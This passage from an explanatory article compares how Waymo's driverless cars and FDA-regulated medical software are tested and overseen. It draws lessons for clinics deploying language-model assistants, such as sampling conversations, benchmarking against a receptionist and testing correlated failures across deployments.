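These plans are optional. They set the criteria for release before the new version exists, but a company that tests many updates on the same patients' data can still overfit to that data.

Rules on drift are less developed. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated an international standard that requires manufacturers to collect feedback from use. Neither rule specifies how to measure a gradual loss of accuracy, and in September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to do it.

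### What could carry over to general-purpose models

The two fields differ most in who controls the testing. Waymo writes, runs and scores its own scenarios, so outsiders depend on its account. Any hospital can run its own external validation without written scenarios, because it has patients the software company has never seen. But it may choose not to, or may lack the staff to do it well. Businesses that buy a language model are in the hospital's position, so the clinic can test its assistant on its own old messages, whatever the developer reports.

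Several parties can keep a driverless car off the road. Waymo's board can refuse a release, California can refuse an operating range, and NHTSA can force a recall. In medicine, the FDA can block a device that it reviews, but for software outside its review, the only check may be the hospital's decision whether to buy it. General-purpose models are mostly in the same position as this unreviewed software.

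Failures in driving are also easier to see. A car that passes a school bus appears on the bus's camera, and engineers can turn the recording into a scenario. A patient whose sepsis was missed looks like any other patient who got worse, so someone has to go back through the records to find the error. Language models' errors are usually hard to see in the same way. A patient whom the clinic's assistant wrongly reassures may never complain, so the clinic should check a random sample of conversations as well as the complaints.

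Waymo's comparison with a reference driver would be useful wherever people can agree on what competent work looks like. The clinic could give each urgent message to a rested receptionist with no other calls to answer, and require the assistant to do at least as well as the receptionist in every group of messages. The clinic could adopt Waymo's coverage check even more easily, by collecting the assistant's real mistakes each month and counting how many were of a kind the suite already contained.

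The power cut suggests that language models should also be tested across many deployments at once, because thousands of customers may depend on one model and one pool of human reviewers. Suppose a calendar service used by 500 clinics fails on a Monday morning, and every assistant passes its patients to the same telephone line. A patient with chest pain would be left on hold, but testing each assistant separately would miss the problem because each handover would be correct.
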